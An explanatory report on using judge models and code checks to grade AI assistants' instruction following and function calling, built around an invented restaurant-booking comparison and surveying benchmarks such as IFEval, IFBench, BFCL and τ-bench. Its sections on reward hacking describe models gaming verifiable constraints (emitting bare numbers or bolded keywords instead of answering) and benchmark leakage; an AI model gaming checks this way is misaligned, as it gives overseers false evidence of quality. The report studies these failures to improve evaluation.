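# Judge models for grading instruction following and function calling: how to run them and what their scores show

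## What a judge model is and what it is asked to grade

A judge model is a language model that grades the output of another model, called the candidate. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that write text in response to text. To test one, evaluators give it tasks and grade each answer. A few lines of code can grade a multiple-choice answer, but a person or a judge model has to read a letter or a piece of advice to grade it.

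Grading with a judge model is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives "autograder" as another name for the judge. The guide describes automated grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI systems.

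The prompt is the text a candidate receives, and the response is the text it returns. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. (The Network's guide calls such a set an "evaluation".) A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark score. Some prompts come with a reference, which is a correct answer that the benchmark's makers supply.

### Two assistants and 500 prompts

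This report uses one invented example throughout. A company handles messages and bookings for restaurants, and its team has to choose between two assistants, A and B, which run on different models. The team has collected 500 prompts like those its customers send, and it runs both assistants on all of them, which gives it 1,000 responses to grade. Some prompts ask for a written reply, and others ask the assistant to book a table.

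Here is one of the writing prompts:

> A guest asks whether we can cook for someone with a nut allergy. Write back that we can. Keep it to one paragraph, use at most 40 words, and ask the guest to phone before the visit.

This prompt tests instruction following, which means following a written request, including its stated limits on content, format and length. The prompt has one limit of each kind. A program can check the format and length limits by counting paragraphs and words. Checking the content limit takes a reader, because "ring us first" and "call ahead" satisfy it as well as "phone" does.

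Many different replies would meet those limits, so the task is open-ended, meaning that there is no single correct text to compare a reply against. A reply could also meet all three limits and still be poor, for example because it is rude. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of a request for a three-bullet summary of a report. One response has its facts right but leaves out the main limitation. Another covers every result but uses five bullets, and a third reads well but misstates a number. Grading them only as right or wrong would hide these differences.

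A booking prompt calls for a different kind of output. In a function call, also known as a tool call, the model names a function and supplies its arguments in a structured form that a program can execute. As OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, explains, the developer first gives the model a list of the available functions. Each has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the function takes and the type of each one. The team's booking function looks like this:

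```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "book_table",
  "description": "Books a table for today.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "restaurant": {"type": "string"},
      "party_size": {"type": "integer"},
      "time": {"type": "string", "description": "24-hour clock, e.g. 18:00"}
    },
    "required": ["restaurant", "party_size", "time"]
  }
}
```

If a customer writes "Get the four of us into Trattoria Lucia at half past seven tonight", the assistant should produce a call to `book_table` with these arguments:

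```json
{"restaurant": "Trattoria Lucia", "party_size": 4, "time": "19:30"}
```

The model only proposes the call. The company's program has to run it and send the result back to the model, which then either writes to the customer or proposes another call.

A good call has to run and have the right effect. If a call gives the party size as the word "four" when the schema asks for an integer, a strict program will reject it. A call that gives the time as 07:30 fits the schema but books a table for the morning instead of the evening. Style and argument order don't matter, so the team can usually write the correct call in advance and use it as the reference. But if the customer hasn't said how many people are coming, the model should ask instead of making a call.

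Deciding whether a call is valid can still be hard. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues give this as one reason the field had no standard benchmark for function calling before theirs, along with the difficulty of collecting enough realistic functions. Their grading code compares the structure of each call with what the task requires instead of executing every function, so the benchmark can cover thousands of functions. Fixed code like this can do much of the team's work on the booking prompts but far less on the writing prompts, where the case for a judge model is strongest.

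### Why shared words and human readers were not enough

Long before chat assistants existed, researchers in machine translation and summarisation graded free text by counting the words it shared with a reference written by a person. BLEU, introduced in 2002, calculates the share of short word sequences in a system's output that also occur in the reference, and penalises output that is too short. ROUGE-L, a related measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

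The nut-allergy prompt is an example of the problem. Suppose the reference answer is "Yes, our kitchen can prepare nut-free dishes. Please phone us before your visit." and the assistants reply as follows.

| | Response | Words also in the reference | Neighbouring word pairs also in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | We would be glad to cook without nuts for you; just call ahead so the chef can plan. | 1 of 18 | 0 of 17 |
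| B | Yes, our kitchen can prepare nut-free dishes. Please email us before your visit. | 12 of 13 | 10 of 12 |

A's reply follows every instruction in the prompt. B's reply breaks an explicit instruction by telling the guest to email, yet it scores much higher than A's on any count of shared words.

Real data has the same problem. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) prints replies on which automatic measures and human graders sharply disagreed. Those replies shared no sequence longer than one word with the reference, so versions of BLEU that count longer sequences score them near zero regardless of quality. A survey, *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), reports that BLEU can work well for translation, the task it was made for, but matches human judgement poorly on dialogue and image captions. That seems natural, because a source sentence determines most of what its translation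 must contain, while a conversational prompt leaves the reply largely open.

*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports the worst figures. It compared such measures with human ratings of open-ended conversation and found correlations of −0.883 for a common version of BLEU and −0.799 for ROUGE-L, where −1 means the two orderings are exactly opposite. Results this extreme may partly reflect the particular systems tested, and the 2020 survey describes the correlation as poor without suggesting that it is negative. A poor correlation is enough to rule out these measures for the team's purposes.

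People read for meaning, and researchers still check other grading methods against human judgement. But human grading is slow. At three minutes a response, one person would need 50 hours to grade the team's 1,000 responses. One person's opinion is weak evidence, so the team would want a second reader, bringing the total to 100 hours. If the supplier of assistant B then released an update, half of that work would have to be redone.

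*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested judge models on material that experts had already graded, including student essays and long biology answers. In several cases, the best judge matched the experts' grades at least as closely as non-expert human graders did, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The non-expert grading was a small pilot, and matching non-experts is a lower bar than matching experts. Even so, the saving is large enough to spend some of it on checks.

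### How judge models came into use

The practice became established in 2023. In March, the developers of the open chatbot Vicuna published a blog post in which they graded its replies with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Other groups were trying similar things. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its usual name and its first systematic test.

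Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench because existing benchmarks gave similar scores to models that users found very different. LLaMA-13B, a model with no training in following instructions, scored 47.0 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Alpaca-13B, the same model after such training, scored 48.1. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. When GPT-4 graded the answers out of ten, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and Alpaca-13B averaged 4.53.

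To test whether GPT-4's grades could be trusted, researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of responses from six models. They cast about 3,000 votes. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, and two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

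Within days, judge scores appeared on a public leaderboard. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) ranked models on three separate measures: a rating from 42,000 votes by visitors to its website, the MT-Bench score from GPT-4, and the MMLU score.

The 85% is not a reliable estimate for a new comparison, because the six models in that test differed greatly in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on the most unevenly matched pairs, but only about 70% of the time on the closest. More capable judges have not solved this problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an analysis that compared twelve judges with votes from ordinary users. Even when all twelve judges picked the same response, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time.

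### Grading a response, scoring a model, ranking two models

The team could use its 1,000 verdicts to decide whether a given response is good, how good an assistant is on average, and whether B is better than A. Each answer builds on the one before, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes the steps. The judge's verdicts go into a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each model. An aggregation rule turns each column into a score, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. The team's grid has 500 rows and two columns, so the ranking shows only which assistant scored higher.

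How accurate a judge needs to be depends on how its verdicts are used. If the company wants to hold back bad replies before guests see them, each verdict has to be right. If it wants an average score for A, mistakes can cancel. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 20 of A's responses and wrongly fails 20 others still gets A's score exactly right. If the company wants to rank the two assistants, even badly wrong scores may do no harm, as long as they are wrong by a similar amount for both.

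A small calculation shows how much these can differ. Suppose careful human graders would pass 350 of A's 500 responses and 400 of B's. The first judge wrongly fails one in ten of each assistant's good responses and makes no other mistakes. The second grades A perfectly but fails 60 of B's good responses, perhaps because B's formatting is plainer.

| Grader | A passes | B passes | Wrong verdicts out of 1,000 | Assistant ranked first |
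|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 350 (70%) | 400 (80%) | – | B |
| First judge | 315 (63%) | 360 (72%) | 75 | B |
| Second judge | 350 (70%) | 340 (68%) | 60 | A |

The second judge gives more accurate individual verdicts but ranks the wrong assistant first, while the first judge ranks them correctly despite getting both averages wrong. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen with real ones. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a 2025 study that assessed 48 judge set-ups by how closely their rankings of models matched a leaderboard based on human judgement. The study found that a judge's quality on single verdicts can differ from its quality on rankings.

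The second question also leaves open which questions the average should cover. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the US standards agency's statistical guidance, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. The team wants to know how the assistants will handle next month's customer requests, and its 500 prompts are a sample of those requests. Sampling adds uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence for a difference on the wider population remains inconclusive.

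On the third question, Raschka points out that preferring one response to another does not prove the winner is good enough to use. B could beat A on most of the 500 prompts and still book tables at the wrong hour too often for the company to release it.

A judge that has ranked other models well may still be unable to rank these two. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on judges of search results, warns that a high correlation between a judge's ranking and a human one is easier to reach when there are many systems and they vary widely in quality. A judge can get a high correlation by telling strong systems from weak ones, even if it can't tell the best few apart. The team has already discarded the weak candidates, so its remaining comparison is probably the harder kind.

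## Choosing tasks that test instruction following

The team could compare models by their published benchmark scores or apply a benchmark's method to its own prompts. Either way, it needs to know how the benchmark scores responses, because a model can do well under one method and badly under another. In some benchmarks of instruction following, a program counts words or looks for a required phrase. In others, a judge answers a list of yes/no questions about each response or picks the better of two responses.

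### Limits that code can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark that needs no judge model. It covers 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one of these instructions.

One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires a name, a location and a year in fewer than 487 words. A sample response reads "(1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876". Only the word limit counts towards the score, so naming the wrong person would not change it.

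An exact check can fail a response over a trivial difference. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text break the match. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program also tries the response without its asterisks, first line or last line, and with every combination of these changes, and passes the response if any version passes. This can pass a response that should fail, because removing a line may bring an overlong response under its word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 met every checkable instruction on 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

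Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint. One requires the response to have two statements for every question, and another forbids consecutive words that start with the same letter. The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request. Like IFEval, IFBench has strict and loose scores. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

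Scores have since risen. The *IFBench Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. IFBench scores don't closely track general ability. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, listed the leading Claude models at between 54.3% and 58.6% in May, although Claude Opus 4.7 was then near the top of Artificial Analysis' index of overall capability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that the mismatch is partly because labs put more training effort into coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following.

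### Full marks for a useless response

A program that checks whether a response meets the limits doesn't check how well it answers the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used code to check the limits in frontier models' IFBench responses and had three judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request itself. Models that met more of the limits tended to give worse answers.

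In one example, the response had to include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which the code gave full credit, while the judges' ratings averaged 2.00. Without the limit, the same model wrote a proper explanation and scored 9.33. A limit of five numbers leaves plenty of room for a real answer, but some loss of quality is unavoidable with IFBench's odder limits. For example, a text in which no two neighbouring words share a first letter will read strangely however good the model is.

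Training a model on code checks can make the problem worse. Pyatkin and colleagues took a version of the open model Tülu and rewarded it only for passing such checks. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme example, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires the response to contain certain keywords, highlight at least six sections and run to at least 972 words. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never gave a price. When the training also rewarded general quality, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 86.1 on IFEval.

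The team could easily make the same mistake with its nut-allergy prompt. A program might check for one paragraph, at most 40 words and the word "phone". This reply passes:

> No, sorry. Please phone before your visit.

The prompt was to tell the guest that the kitchen can help, but the model wrote that the kitchen can't. Also, a model with a middling IFBench score is not necessarily a poor assistant. Some models may score lower because they keep answering the request when a constraint gets in the way.

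### A list of questions for the judge

Many instructions are clear to a reader but hard to check with code. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, handled these by splitting each request into yes/no questions. Their benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. One of the harder instructions asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions:

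1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each start with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Is there a summary after the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

Code could answer the fifth question, but the fourth and eighth need a reader. No question gives partial credit, so a single two-sentence review makes the answer to the third "no", and a response with only that fault earns seven points out of eight. The benchmark score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions.

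*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds up to five constraints to an instruction, one at a time, to see where models start to fail. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, and then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The benchmark has 820 instructions. Code grades those with closed answers, and a judge model grades the open-ended ones. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 satisfied only about three constraints in a row on average.

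FollowBench scores both the share of individual constraints that a model meets and the share of responses that meet every constraint. The choice between these scores can change which model ranks first. Suppose two models each answer ten prompts with eight constraints per prompt. The first misses one constraint on every prompt, while the second meets every constraint on eight prompts and none on the other two. The first model then scores higher on individual constraints (87.5% against 80%) but lower on full responses (0% against 80%).

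| Model | Limits met | Responses that meet every limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 0 of 10 |
| Second | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 10 |

For replies that go straight to guests, the second model is clearly more useful, and the team should use the all-limits score. The other score is still worth keeping because it shows which limits cause failures.

Newer benchmarks have longer lists of criteria, called rubrics. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), human experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and their rubrics. *RubricEval* (2026) counts an average of 9.8 criteria for each AdvancedIF task that includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), while InFoBench averages 4.5 questions per instruction.

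The most recent results come from *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. The first set has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints taken from IFBench, and code checks whether the responses meet them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of these tasks. Averaged over all 14 models, the pass rate was 33.4% on tasks with one constraint, 20.5% on those with two, and only 12.5% on those with three.

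The second set has 1,471 tasks, each with a rubric of about seven criteria. Judges mark most of the criteria, and code marks the rest. Models met 90.6% of the individual criteria, but their pass rates for whole tasks ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. This gap isn't surprising, because if each criterion had an independent 90.6% chance of being met, a model would meet all seven about half the time (0.906⁷ ≈ 0.50).

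Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the rubric tasks, but its lead may be partly because it wrote them and was one of the three judges. Switching judges changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average but hardly affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using code to check format limits and a judge for the rest, and paying more attention to rankings than to absolute scores. Their advice assumes that the judge can tell whether a response meets a single limit, which *MCJudgeBench* (2026) was designed to test.

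A rubric covers only what its writer thought to include, so a rude reply can get full marks if no criterion covers tone. Adding a vague criterion doesn't solve this. One of InFoBench's easier items asks whether a questionnaire is "helpful" for hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to agree on what "helpful" means.

### Asking which response is better

A judge can also skip the list and pick the better of two responses. AlpacaEval does this with 805 prompts, mostly from earlier collections of instructions. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. One prompt asks for the names of famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. It sets no limits on the answer, so a model earns credit when its response is more accurate, more complete or more pleasant to read than the baseline's.

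Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts come from users of the public website Chatbot Arena. A language model screened them for qualities such as specificity and the need for specialist knowledge, to find prompts that separate strong models. The original version has 500 prompts and uses a March 2023 GPT-4 model as its baseline, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. WildBench has 1,024 tasks from WildChat and gives the judge a checklist for each one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *OmniBench* that such checklists may not suit very open-ended or unusual questions.

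A preference is a single verdict on several qualities at once. Here are two replies to the nut-allergy prompt:

> **Reply 1.** Yes, we can cook without nuts. Phone before you come.

> **Reply 2.** Thank you for asking! We would be delighted to cook a nut-free meal for you. Please call us before your visit so our chef can talk you through the menu and have everything ready when you arrive.

The second reply is warmer, and many guests would prefer it, but it has 43 words, three over the limit. If a judge picks it, the team can't tell whether the judge failed to detect the extra words or detected them but gave more weight to tone. With longer answers, factual accuracy also affects the verdict.

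*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found LLMBar unreliable for testing whether a program can detect when an output violates an instruction. LLMBar pairs each instruction with a preferred output and a worse one, but the preferred output doesn't necessarily follow the instruction.

All three benchmarks are dated. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page gives May 2025 as the last data update, and two OpenAI models from September 2024 lead the results on Stanford's page. Artificial Analysis lists about 40 evaluations, including none of the three. An old baseline is part of the problem, since comparisons with it are not very informative once almost every new model beats it. The method is still useful. Pyatkin and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 to notice that training on code checks had damaged general quality. The team can compare A with B directly, so it doesn't need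 a baseline.

### Conversations and professional tasks

Users may mention something important only once. MultiChallenge has 273 conversations that test for failures to account for earlier turns, such as breaking an instruction. A judge grades the final response with a rubric specific to that conversation. In a similar test for a restaurant assistant, a guest might say in her first message that her son can't eat nuts, ask about parking and opening hours, and then ask for a dessert suggestion. The assistant would earn credit only for suggesting a dessert without nuts.

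Longer conversations aren't always harder. Xu and colleagues found no effect of length between four and ten turns, and models met limits from the first turn as often as limits from the last. They cite *SEQUOR* (2026), where accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations. It may also matter that ComplexIF uses fixed text for the assistant's earlier turns and scores only the last response, while in SEQUOR a judge checks every limit in force at every turn.

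HealthBench, from OpenAI, tests instruction following less directly. It has 5,000 conversations about health, with rubrics written by physicians. A response can earn points for things the user needed but didn't ask for. For example, someone describing chest pain is unlikely to ask whether to call an ambulance, but a physician can make that advice a criterion. Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points.

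A restaurant version might give 5 points for telling the guest that the kitchen can help and 5 for asking them to phone, and subtract 8 for promising that the food can't contain any trace of nuts. A reply that did all three would score 2 out of 10. The team may want to be stricter about allergies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in which any serious invented claim reduces the whole task's score to zero.

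HealthBench is a weak test of whether a model can keep to 40 words, and its scores depend on the grader and the scoring rules. Artificial Analysis grades it with GPT-4.1 and adjusts the scores for length. It uses GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional, a separate set of 525 tasks.

### Saturated benchmarks and leaked prompts

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. IFEval is saturated. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 95.0% and an average of 84.4% across 64 models. A lead of one percentage point comes from about five of the 541 prompts. IFBench is less saturated, with a top score of 83.3%. Artificial Analysis no longer counts IFBench towards its main index and reports it separately.

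High scores can also come from training on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers.

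ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The method only catches items a model recites exactly, so the leakage could be greater.

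None of those 20 benchmarks tests instruction following, so the figures don't show that IFEval or IFBench has leaked. There is better evidence that models have been trained on the same kinds of limit as these two benchmarks without seeing the test prompts, which is a milder problem. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction led directly to good IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench. One version of Tülu scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Part of that gap must be because IFBench's limits are harder, but the training experiments suggest that familiarity matters too.

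Fresh prompts help with both problems. OmniBench collects real questions from Chinese websites and apps and has a process for regular updates, though only 4% of its 1,267 questions follow each week's news. The team's own set of real customer requests is better for its purpose because it has never been public, and the team should keep it private.

### What the team gives to code and what it gives to a judge

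Suppose that 300 of the team's 500 prompts ask for a written reply. For each one, the team lists the requirements and decides who should check them. The nut-allergy prompt comes out like this:

| Requirement | Checked by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Code | The program can look for blank lines |
| At most 40 words | Code | Counting is exact, and gives the same answer every time |
| Says that the kitchen can cook for the guest | Judge | There are many ways to say yes |
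| Asks the guest to phone before the visit | Judge | A keyword check would pass "no need to phone" |
| Is polite and makes no unsafe promise | Judge | The prompt doesn't mention it, but the company needs it |

The code for the first two rows is short:

```python
def passes_code_checks(reply):
    paragraphs = [p for p in reply.split("\n\n") if p.strip()]
    return len(paragraphs) == 1 and len(reply.split()) <= 40
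```

Even this involves some decisions, such as having the program count "nut-free" as one word and treat a single line break as part of the same paragraph. The team should settle such points before it sees any results. It should also use the strict form of each check, because IFEval's loose score doesn't penalize an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:", which the guest would receive here.

The last row of the table contains two requirements, and the judge should mark them separately. A reply that makes an unsafe promise about allergies fails as a whole, even if everything else in it is right. Tone is harder to mark yes or no, so the team also plans to have the judge compare A's reply with B's, and will report those preferences separately from the results on the limits.

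Before running anything, the team should check that each prompt can be satisfied. If a prompt asked for a description of a 12-course menu in 20 words, both assistants would lose marks for the team's mistake. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. The team can do the same, or write one acceptable reply to each prompt by hand.

The prompts may also turn out to be too easy. If both assistants meet every requirement on 280 of the 300, only the other 20 can show a difference between them. The easy prompts still belong in the set, because customers send prompts like them and the average has to reflect that. The team can write another 50 prompts with more limits, or with limits spread over several messages, and report those results separately.

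## Choosing tasks that test function calling

The other 200 of the team's 500 prompts are about booking a table. To grade a response to one of them, the team can look at the call, the bookings that exist afterwards, the final message to the customer, or the whole record of calls and messages. Code can check the call and the bookings, while the message and the record usually need a judge. The choice matters because a response can pass one of these checks and fail another.

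### Comparing the call with accepted answers

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from Patil and colleagues, grades single requests by the structure of the call. Each task comes with the functions the model may use, and the accepted answers sit in a separate file, as NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* shows. The grading code parses the model's output into a tree that holds the function name and each argument, which removes differences in spacing and punctuation. It then makes these checks:

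1. The function name matches the accepted one.
2. Every required argument is present, and there are no unexpected ones.
3. Each value has the right type, such as an integer for a party size.
4. Each value is on the list of accepted values for that argument.

A call has to pass all four. If an argument is a list, *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) requires its items to be in the right order.

Some requests need several calls at once. If a customer wants a table for four at Trattoria Lucia and a table for six at another restaurant, the assistant can make the two calls in either order, but it gets no credit unless both match the expected calls.

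Some evaluators give these rules to a judge instead of running the code. The judge prompt in *UniACE* (2026) is strict about function names but accepts a string in place of an integer when the meaning is the same. A party size written as the string "4" could pass there but fail a strict type check, so two scores labelled BFCL may be based on different rules.

In other tasks, the right answer is to make no call. One example in EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a page from the documentation of an open-source testing tool, asks for the area of a triangle when the only available function calculates body mass index. BFCL's score includes 1,124 tasks like this. A model that never called a function would get full marks on them, so a high score on these tasks means little without tasks that do need a call.

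Suppose 40 of a team's 200 booking prompts leave out the party size. If code checks only that the assistant made no booking on those 40, an assistant that never responded would pass them all, which is 20% of the test. The team also needs to check that the assistant asked how many people are coming.

### Checking what changed

Structure matching works best when there is only one sensible call. In longer tasks, a model can reach the right result by several routes, so checking the result is easier.

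BFCL's multi-turn part has 800 conversations in which the functions act on a simulated system, such as a set of files. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, code compares the system's state with the expected state after each turn. Lookups don't change the system's state, so the code also checks that the model's calls include the minimum sequence needed. Extra calls, such as listing the same folder twice, don't count against the model, but a turn fails if it takes more than 20 steps.

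*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added a simulated customer, played by a language model, and a company policy that the assistant must follow. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The assistant passes if the return is its only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

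This check can pass a response that breaks the policy. Yao and colleagues give the example of an assistant that processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which leaves the final database the same as if the customer had confirmed.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced telecom tasks in which the simulated customer has tools too. The assistant might have to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode, after which code checks whether the phone has service. The 114 telecom tasks rely only on code that checks the final state. The benchmark also supports grading by a database comparison, required strings, a list of expected calls, or a plain-language statement such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Plain-language statements need a judge, and *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, used GPT-4.1.

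Simulated customers make mistakes. When annotators reviewed τ²-Bench conversations, they found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. In 13%, 12% and 6% respectively, the error was serious enough to prevent the assistant from completing the task. The tasks have also had errors, and *SEATauBench* used corrected versions of the retail and airline sets.

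*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests office work across 47 simulated apps. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The assistant has to find the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary to a particular Slack channel. Six of the task's 11 checks cover things that must not happen. For example, the other meetings must keep their names, and nothing may appear in the general channel. Without checks like these, an assistant could get credit for reaching the right person even if it emailed everyone in the company.

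How an assistant completes a task doesn't affect its score, so one that updates a record five times instead of once scores the same, though at a higher cost. Tasks earn no partial credit, and in April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed only 9.9% of them.

Artificial Analysis scores its own version differently, giving the model the share of a task's objectives it met, or zero if it did anything forbidden. A model that met three of four objectives and did nothing forbidden would score 0% under the original rule and 75% under this one, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Neither rule should give credit for a condition that was true before the model started. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) notes that the current version of AutomationBench removes such credit so that a model can't score by doing nothing.

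State checks take more work to set up because someone has to build the simulated system and work out the right final state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which has 555 tasks about customer records, confirms that a reference solution can reach the required state from a fresh start. The team should do the same for its own booking tasks before it blames an assistant for a failure.

### What BFCL version 4 added

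Version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format. The search part has 200 tasks, and in half of them the search results come without text snippets. The memory part has 155 tasks for each of three ways of storing information. The format part tests whether a model still makes correct calls when the format of the prompt or of the required output changes.

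The format tests don't count towards the overall score. EvalScope gives the weights for the rest, along with results from a short trial of the model qwen-plus on ten tasks from each subset:

| Part of BFCL | Tasks | Weight | qwen-plus, short trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and memory | 665 | 40% | 35.8% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 800 | 30% | 37.5% |
| Single requests contributed by users | 1,351 | 10% | 85.0% |
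| Single requests written by experts | 1,150 | 10% | 85.0% |
| No suitable function | 1,124 | 10% | 95.0% |

The overall score is 0.4 × 35.8 + 0.3 × 37.5 + 0.1 × (85 + 85 + 95), or 52.1%. With equal weights for the five parts, it would be 67.7%. Search, memory and multi-turn conversations make up 29% of the tasks but 70% of the weight in the overall score. A team whose assistant takes simple bookings in a single message will learn more from the scores on single requests than from the overall score.

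### Judging the final answer

When a customer asks a question, the result is the answer itself, and there may be no database change to check. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) grades answers of this kind. It contains 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools, and each server offers a set of related tools. A task typically needs three to six calls, and the model has to pick the right tools from a list of 10 to 25 that includes plausible wrong ones.

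Each task has a list of factual claims that a correct answer must contain. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, publishes the judging procedure. The judge receives the prompt, the model's final answer, one claim and guidance on scoring it. It scores the claim 1 if the answer gets it fully right, 0.5 if partly right, and 0 if wrong or missing. The task's coverage is the average of its claim scores, and the task passes if coverage is 0.75 or higher.

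To answer one prompt, a model must find the abstract of a research paper and the start date and locality of the user's most engaging advertising campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaign data. It scored 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 on the five claims, so its coverage was 0.4 and it failed.

A coverage threshold of 0.75 lets some serious errors through. Suppose a guest asks whether a restaurant is open on Sunday, has parking, allows dogs and can cook without nuts. An answer that is wrong only about the nuts has a coverage of exactly 0.75 and passes, although it would fail under the paper's rule that coverage must exceed the threshold. The team should fail such an answer regardless of its coverage, as it does with unsafe allergy promises on the writing prompts.

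Scores also depend on the test conditions. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge, allowed retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 calls. Claude Opus 4.5, which had led with 62.3%, now scores 69.8%. Muse Spark 1.1 now leads with 88.1%.

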